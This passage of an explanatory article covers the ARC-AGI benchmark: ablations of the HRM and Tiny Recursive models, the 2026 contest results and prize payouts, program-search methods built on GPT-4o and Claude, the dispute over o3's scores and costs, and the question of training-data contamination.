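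The ARC Prize Foundation tested the model itself and published its findings on 15 August 2025 as *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. On the semi-private tasks, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. That was lower than the company's figure but still remarkable for so small a network. The Foundation then removed or replaced one part at a time, measuring the effect on the public tasks:

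- **The two-part design.** An ordinary network of the same size, put in its place, came within about five points.
- **The refinement loop.** HRM passes its answer back through the whole network several times. A single round of refinement added 13 points compared with none, and it was most useful to have the loop during training.
- **Practice on other puzzles.** When the Foundation trained HRM only on the example pairs of the tasks it would have to solve, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% after the full training.
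- **Altered copies of the puzzles.** HRM trained on 1,000 altered versions of each task, but about 300 gave nearly the same result.

HRM's hierarchy therefore contributed little to its score. Most of the score came from the refinement loop and from training directly on the examples in the test tasks, which makes HRM a form of test-time training with almost no prior training.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, tested this conclusion again by building a simpler model. Her Tiny Recursive Model is a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters that keeps a current answer and a block of working notes. In each cycle, it updates the notes several times using the puzzle, the answer and the old notes, then uses the notes to revise the answer. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times. During training it receives a correction after every cycle, so it learns to improve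 a poor answer as well as to produce a good one.

Her paper, *Less is More*, reported that her model scored 45% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on those of ARC-AGI-2. The model beat HRM on both with about a quarter of the parameters and without HRM's hierarchy, which suggests that the hierarchy was not essential. The paper won the $50,000 first-place paper prize for 2025. NVARC also included a version of the model in its winning entry, though the larger language model accounted for most of the entry's score.

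The other two paper prizes went to other forms of refinement and test-time training. In the second-placed paper, a language model wrote programs, revised the ones that failed and then trained on its own attempts. Even failed programs were useful, because each was a correct solution to a different puzzle with the outputs it had produced. Isaac Liao, who came third, used no pretraining. He trained a 76,000-parameter network from scratch on each task to search for the most compact description of its grids, and this method solved about 20% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

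### Four teams above 85%

In the 2026 contest, Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. The 2025 winner had scored about 24%. Tufa Labs, a Swiss research company that had entered the 2025 contest with MindsAI, came second, and two more teams also passed 85%.

Overfitting to the live standings is unlikely to explain the scores, because the final ranking used different tasks. A lucky selection of tasks is also a poor explanation for the result as a whole, because four separate teams passed the 85% mark.

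The coverage is much less clear about how Chen's system works. EconoTimes described it only as an offline system. Faisal credited the year's progress in general to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", without saying what Chen had used or how much each contributed. Under the rules, the program could not have called a commercial model over the internet while solving the tasks.

Two weaker entries give some idea of how the field moved past 24%. Case and Danger's program AlexNot has no neural network. It evolves short programs and selects for those that describe the examples most compactly. It solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation tasks (13.33%), for a few thousandths of a cent each. It ran on all 240 hidden tasks in less than five minutes, which left time to run NVARC's published program as well. The combination scored 31.53% on the live standings, where NVARC alone had scored 27.64%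 in 2025. The gain of about four points is consistent with Li and colleagues' 2024 finding that written programs and direct predictions succeed on different tasks, but it is small compared with the remaining gap to 91.25%.

The second entry was a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch. Faisal reported that it scored 35.69% on the live standings. It beat NVARC, the previous year's winner, with about a fiftieth of the parameters.

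Some of the remaining improvement probably came from better preparation. Contestants in 2026 could start from the published code of every 2025 winner, and the language models available for inventing practice puzzles and writing code had improved greatly. Participation also grew. Faisal counted 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries across the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 contests, compared with 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries in 2025, when there was only one contest. These changes happened at the same time, so it is unclear which was decisive.

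### Who received the money

Chen very probably won the Grand Prize as well as first place. EconoTimes reported that he did, and the size of his reported winnings supports this. Faisal put Chen's winnings at roughly $450,000 "across the top score and paper tracks". ARC Prize's published terms set first place at $75,000 and the Grand Prize at $275,000. Without the Grand Prize, Chen could have won at most $225,000 from the ARC-AGI-2 contest, even with the whole bonus for reaching 85%. The other $225,000 would have had to come from the ARC-AGI-3 contest, where he finished second to Tufa Labs, and the paper awards, where Alexis Fox and colleagues took first place.

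Faisal's report that all four teams shared the $150,000 bonus is plausible, even though the rules reserved it for the first team. ARC Prize scored the final entries together after the contest closed, so there was no obvious way to tell which team had been first. The 2026 rules also allowed the organisers to give "more or fewer awards" than planned. An equal split would have paid each team $37,500. With first place and the Grand Prize, Chen would then have earned $387,500 from the ARC-AGI-2 contest. The remaining $60,000 or so of Faisal's figure could have come from Chen's second place in the ARC-AGI-3 contest, a paper award or a larger share of the bonus.

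The paper awards drew 708 submissions, up from 90 in 2025 and 47 in 2024. Faisal's article incorrectly gives 90 as the 2024 figure.

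## Commercial models above 85%, and the dispute over what that showed

OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks in December 2024, two years before any contest entry passed 85%. It used far more computing power than the contest allowed, and researchers still disagree about how much of the result came from reasoning, search or practice on similar puzzles. The disagreement began six months before o3's result, when outsiders got much better scores from weaker models.

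### Thousands of programs for one puzzle

GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024, solved about 5% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks when it had to produce the answer grid directly. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, had it write Python programs instead. His method took four steps for each task:

1. GPT-4o receives the grids as images and as several kinds of text, along with hand-written examples of careful reasoning.
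2. It writes about 5,000 programs, each a guess at the rule.
3. Greenblatt's software runs them on the example pairs and picks the 12 most promising. GPT-4o sees where each one went wrong and writes about 3,000 corrected versions.
4. The programs that reproduce every example vote on the answer to the test grid.

In the mirror puzzle from the first section, a program that slides coloured cells to the right-hand edge fits the first two examples but fails the third, so it gets no vote.

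This method solved 50% of a random sample of 100 public evaluation tasks with three attempts per task, and 48% with the two attempts the contest allows. Revision raised the score from 37% to 50%. Doubling the number of first drafts added only about three points, and Greenblatt estimated that he would have needed 100,000 drafts per task to reach 50% without revision. He scored 43% on the semi-private tasks, where ARC Prize said he used 2,048 programs per task.

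Jeremy Berman took revision further in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (2024), using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to improve its own programs over four generations. His software ranked programs by how many example grids they got completely right, then by how many individual cells they got right. The model then rewrote the best programs after seeing their mistakes.

Ranking alone can discard useful programs. If 30 programs solve the first two examples and one other solves only the third, the top ten will leave out the only program that solves the third. Some of Berman's prompts therefore combined several parents that together solved all the examples.

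Berman compared one batch of 200 programs with four generations of 50 on 60 training tasks. The single batch solved 42 tasks and the four generations solved 45, a difference too small to show which was better. The full system scored 53.6% on the semi-private tasks with up to 500 programs per task.

### The two o3 scores

Two weeks after Berman set that record, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gave results for two settings that OpenAI had chosen, which differed in the number of samples. Mitchell (2024), in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, interpreted samples as separate attempts at a task, with the most common answer used as the final one.

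| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 semi-private tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public evaluation tasks | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Text generated, semi-private tasks | 33.5 million tokens | 5.7 billion tokens |
| Time per semi-private task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated cost per semi-private task | $26 | $4,560 |

Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Both settings used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, or very roughly 40,000 words of reasoning about one small puzzle.

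The costs are estimates because OpenAI had not set a price for the model. The first estimate for the smaller run was $20 a task, and *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) gave $3,460 for the larger one. Chollet and colleagues later put the smaller run at $200 a task and the larger at $20,000. The figures in the table use the price of o3-pro, a later OpenAI product.

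The smaller run took first place on the public leaderboard, which capped spending at $10,000. ARC Prize now lists the run's cost on the public tasks as $66,772, apparently well over the cap, but Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original figure as $6,677. The run's 111 million tokens would cost about $8,900 at the o3-pro price, so the $66,772 figure is probably left over from an earlier repricing.

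Neither run could win the Grand Prize, because o3 could not run offline on Kaggle and OpenAI did not publish its code. Both scores also came from the semi-private set instead of the private one.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version on 75% of the public training tasks, or 300 of the 400. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training had helped.

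The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version from the preview that scored 87.5%, which the public never got to use. ARC Prize measured the released version at about 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort and below 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Chollet's case for a breakthrough short of AGI

Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough". GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, despite a large increase in scale, so he concluded that further scaling alone could not have produced o3's 75.7%. In his view, older language models stored a vast number of small procedures and retrieved whichever best fitted the prompt. Solving a new puzzle requires a new combination of procedures, and he thought o3 could build one by searching through possible chains of thought.

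The idea that o3 used search was a guess, because OpenAI had not disclosed how the system worked. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom Mitchell quoted, thought o3 could be a single language model producing text in the ordinary way. The jump in scores was real either way, but if Lambert was right, there is less reason to see o3 as a break with earlier language models.

Chollet did not think o3 was AGI. Even in the larger run, o3 failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some he considered easy for people. He expected o3 to score below 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2, and a smart person to score above 95%. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

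Chollet's doubts that o3 would do well on ARC-AGI-2 proved right for the released version, but commercial models reached 85% on that test 13 months after its launch. On ARC-AGI-3, they went from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months, with help from the provider's adapter. By Chollet's criterion, the gap between people and AI has reopened with each new test but closed faster each time.

### Costly search and training for the test

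Pfister and Jud argued that o3 had solved the puzzles by "massive trialling" of known operations. They said this was possible because every ARC rule combines a small stock of basic operations, such as moving or recolouring a shape, and a solver can check any guess against the examples before it answers. Most problems outside mathematics and programming don't let a solver test guesses without consequences; for example, pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink.

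They also argued that ARC removes the hardest part of many problems, deciding how to frame them, because the solver always knows it is looking for a rule that turns one grid into another. They proposed instead testing AI in unfamiliar simulated worlds, such as a four-dimensional gas planet where it must produce a chemical element. ARC-AGI-3 later took a step in this direction with its unexplained games.

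This describes what ARC leaves out well, but it explains o3's score less well. With six attempts per task, o3 scored 75.7%, about 22 points more than Berman had achieved with up to 500 programs. Increasing the attempts to 1,024 added only 12 points. If o3 succeeded by trying a huge number of possibilities, most of that search must have happened within each long chain of thought. Those chains were also in ordinary language, so a computer could not check them by running them on the examples, as it can with a Python program.

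Greenblatt had already answered a similar objection to his own method. He argued that choosing the best of 6,000 random Python programs would solve almost no tasks, so GPT-4o must have learned something from the examples to make guesses that were close to right. He thought this learning was real but much weaker than a person's.

Mitchell first called o3's approach "brute-force compute", but withdrew the term because a trained model was guiding the search. She still thought that o3 and the 2024 contest winners violated the idea that had attracted her to ARC, which was that a solver should need little or no practice on such puzzles, only a few examples of each rule and modest computing power. In her earlier post, *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, she had compared this with chess, where strong human players search far fewer moves than a computer because they understand the position.

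The criticism that o3 was trained for the test applies at least as much to the contest entries. For example, NVARC trained its winning 2025 program on about 100,000 invented puzzles. Training on public tasks does not reveal the rules of the hidden ones, but it makes the score a poorer measure of learning from little experience.

### Right answers from the wrong rules

A correct grid does not prove that a model found the intended rule. Mitchell gave the example of a neural network that had mastered the video game Breakout, then played far worse when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had apparently learned which actions went with which screen images without learning the concept of a paddle.

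*Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, by Beger, Fu and colleagues, tested o3 for the same problem. They used ConceptARC, a set of simple puzzles that each test one idea, such as top and bottom, and asked the model to state its rule as well as draw the answer. On one top-and-bottom puzzle, o3 drew the correct grid, but the rule it stated had nothing to do with top and bottom and didn't fit two of the examples.

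*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) extended the comparison to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers judged the rules by hand. Given the grids as text, the best models matched human accuracy but stated the intended rule less often than people did. This supports Mitchell's suspicion that accuracy overstates what the models understand. Still, many of the models' rules were the intended ones, so their success was not an illusion.

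### Whether earlier models could read the grids

Other researchers thought that low scores had understated how well the older models reasoned. Greenblatt found that GPT-4o could not reliably read colours from images larger than 12 by 12 cells and was poor even at 8 by 8. A person would also struggle to solve the puzzles from a list of digits without drawing them. Mikel Bober-Irizar, an AI researcher who studied the tasks o3 had missed, similarly argued that language models failed more often as grids grew larger, although size made much less difference to people.

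The ConceptARC results support part of this argument. When the models received images instead of text, their accuracy fell sharply, but they often understood a puzzle well enough to describe the intended rule even when they failed to draw the answer.

Perception cannot be the whole explanation, however. The released o3 scored about 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format and maximum grid size. The added difficulty came largely from rules with several interacting parts.

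Even close inspection of a model's reasoning may not show whether it reasoned badly or misread the grid. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, described models that reasoned for 20 minutes and then called an obviously lopsided object symmetrical. He blamed "dead reasoning zones", subjects on which a model's logic breaks down, but a model that had misread a few cells could make the same mistake.

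### A sign of general progress?

When Knoop and Chollet launched the prize, they declared that progress towards AGI had stalled. Greenblatt disagreed from the start, predicting that ARC-AGI would become one of many tests that larger language models solved with suitable tools. To people who shared his view, o3 seemed to refute the founders. A later revision of *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory, Mental Imagery* (2022) went further, citing o3's ARC score and its results in mathematics and programming as grounds for calling it "a form of AGI", though one that made strange mistakes.

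Chollet replied that o3 succeeded because of a new idea, reasoning at test time, and not because of scale. The dispute was partly over labels. Greenblatt had never claimed that a larger model would be enough on its own, and o3 was still built around a language model. The founders were right that having models like GPT-4o answer directly would not solve ARC. But researchers found a better approach within six months, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that progress had stalled.

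A high ARC score alone is weak evidence of general ability. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) attributed the rising scores to companies tuning their systems to a well-known target. Greenblatt doubted that ARC was a good guide to transformative AI, because six days of work on prompts had raised his score without necessarily helping on more important tasks.

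ARC Prize (2025) took a position between the two camps. It noted that reasoning models had improved greatly at competition mathematics and programming as well as at ARC. In all three, the models already contain a lot of relevant knowledge and a computer can check the answers. ARC Prize considered tasks with both features ready for reliable automation without further scientific advances.

### From under 3% to 85% on ARC-AGI-2

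ARC-AGI-2 briefly restored the gap between people and commercial models. The scores below are for hidden tasks.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3, released version | under 3% | – |
| Mid-2025 | xAI's Grok 4 | about 16% | $2–4 |
| September 2025 | Berman's system, using Grok 4 | 29.4% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $31 |
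| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | $1.87 |

Berman's new system evolved instructions in plain English, because many ARC-AGI-2 rules were too awkward to express in Python. Grok 4 wrote 30 sets of instructions, and other copies of the model tried them on the example grids. The system then revised each of the best five sets and combined their ideas in five more. It also scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 for $8.42 a task. Berman called this 25 times as efficient as o3, based on an estimate that o3 cost $200 a task. ARC Prize's current estimate for o3 is about $26, which would put the system's cost at about a third of o3's.

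Poetiq, a start-up, built a refinement loop that writes code, runs it and fixes the errors. ARC Prize found that it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 a task. Later that month, Poetiq reported 75% with GPT-5.2 for less than $8 a task. As The Decoder noted, that result came from public tasks, on which many models do better than on hidden ones, so it doesn't belong in the table.

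GPT-5.5 was the first commercial model to reach 85%, but it led Gemini 3 Deep Think by only about half a task out of 120. The fall in cost is more informative. GPT-5.5 achieved its score on a harder test than o3's, at less than a tenth of the price of o3's cheaper run. This undermines the claim that such scores require very expensive computing, though GPT-5.5's price of $1.87 per task was still about nine times what a contest entry could spend.

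### Signs of ARC in the training data

The Foundation found evidence that models had absorbed a good deal of ARC material. Its prompts contain grids of digits and never mention ARC or its colours, but when it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colours in the public ARC files. The model had identified the puzzle as ARC from the layout alone.

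This example suggests that the model had extensive exposure to public ARC tasks, but not that it had seen the hidden ones. Knowing that 3 means green does not solve a puzzle. However, ARC Prize warned that exposure to public tasks can inflate scores when the hidden tasks are very similar, even if a model has memorised no answers. It could not tell whether companies had trained on ARC deliberately, or how much this had helped.

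The finding leaves the organisers with a trade-off, because closely matching the public and hidden sets makes scores easier to compare but also makes practice on the public tasks more useful.

### Forecasts, and what counts as 85%

In June 2024, Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that three leading engineers, with $10 million of computing and a year to adapt GPT-4o, could reach 85% on the public evaluation tasks for less than $100 per task. He gave a 30% chance that his own method could do so with a next-generation model that had much better vision. Nobody ran either experiment as he described it, but six months later o3 scored 82.8% on those tasks at its cheaper setting and 91.5% at its more expensive one, so progress was faster than his forecasts implied.

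On Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, traders argued over whether Greenblatt's result settled the question *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024?* The title required more than 50%, but one trader pointed out that the detailed criteria required at least 50%. Another objected that the score of a system built around GPT-4o should not count as the model's score.

Questions about the 85% mark have the same problem. Three reasonable versions give different answers:

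| Event | "Grand Prize claimed" | "85% on the private set" | "85% by any system" |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024: o3 scores 87.5% on semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks | No | No | Yes |
| April 2026: GPT-5.5 scores 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2 | No | No | Yes |
| December 2026: Chen scores 91.25% on private ARC-AGI-2 tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A forecaster who said in mid-2024 that a system would reach 85% by the end of 2025 was therefore right about "any system" and wrong about the other two. The "Yes" for the Grand Prize in December 2026 is based on an EconoTimes report that Chen won it. The organisers had stopped requiring a score of 85% for that award, so the first two columns could have differed.

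A question specifically about the private set of ARC-AGI-1 would be even harder to settle, because the contest switched to ARC-AGI-2 before any entry came close to the 85% target.
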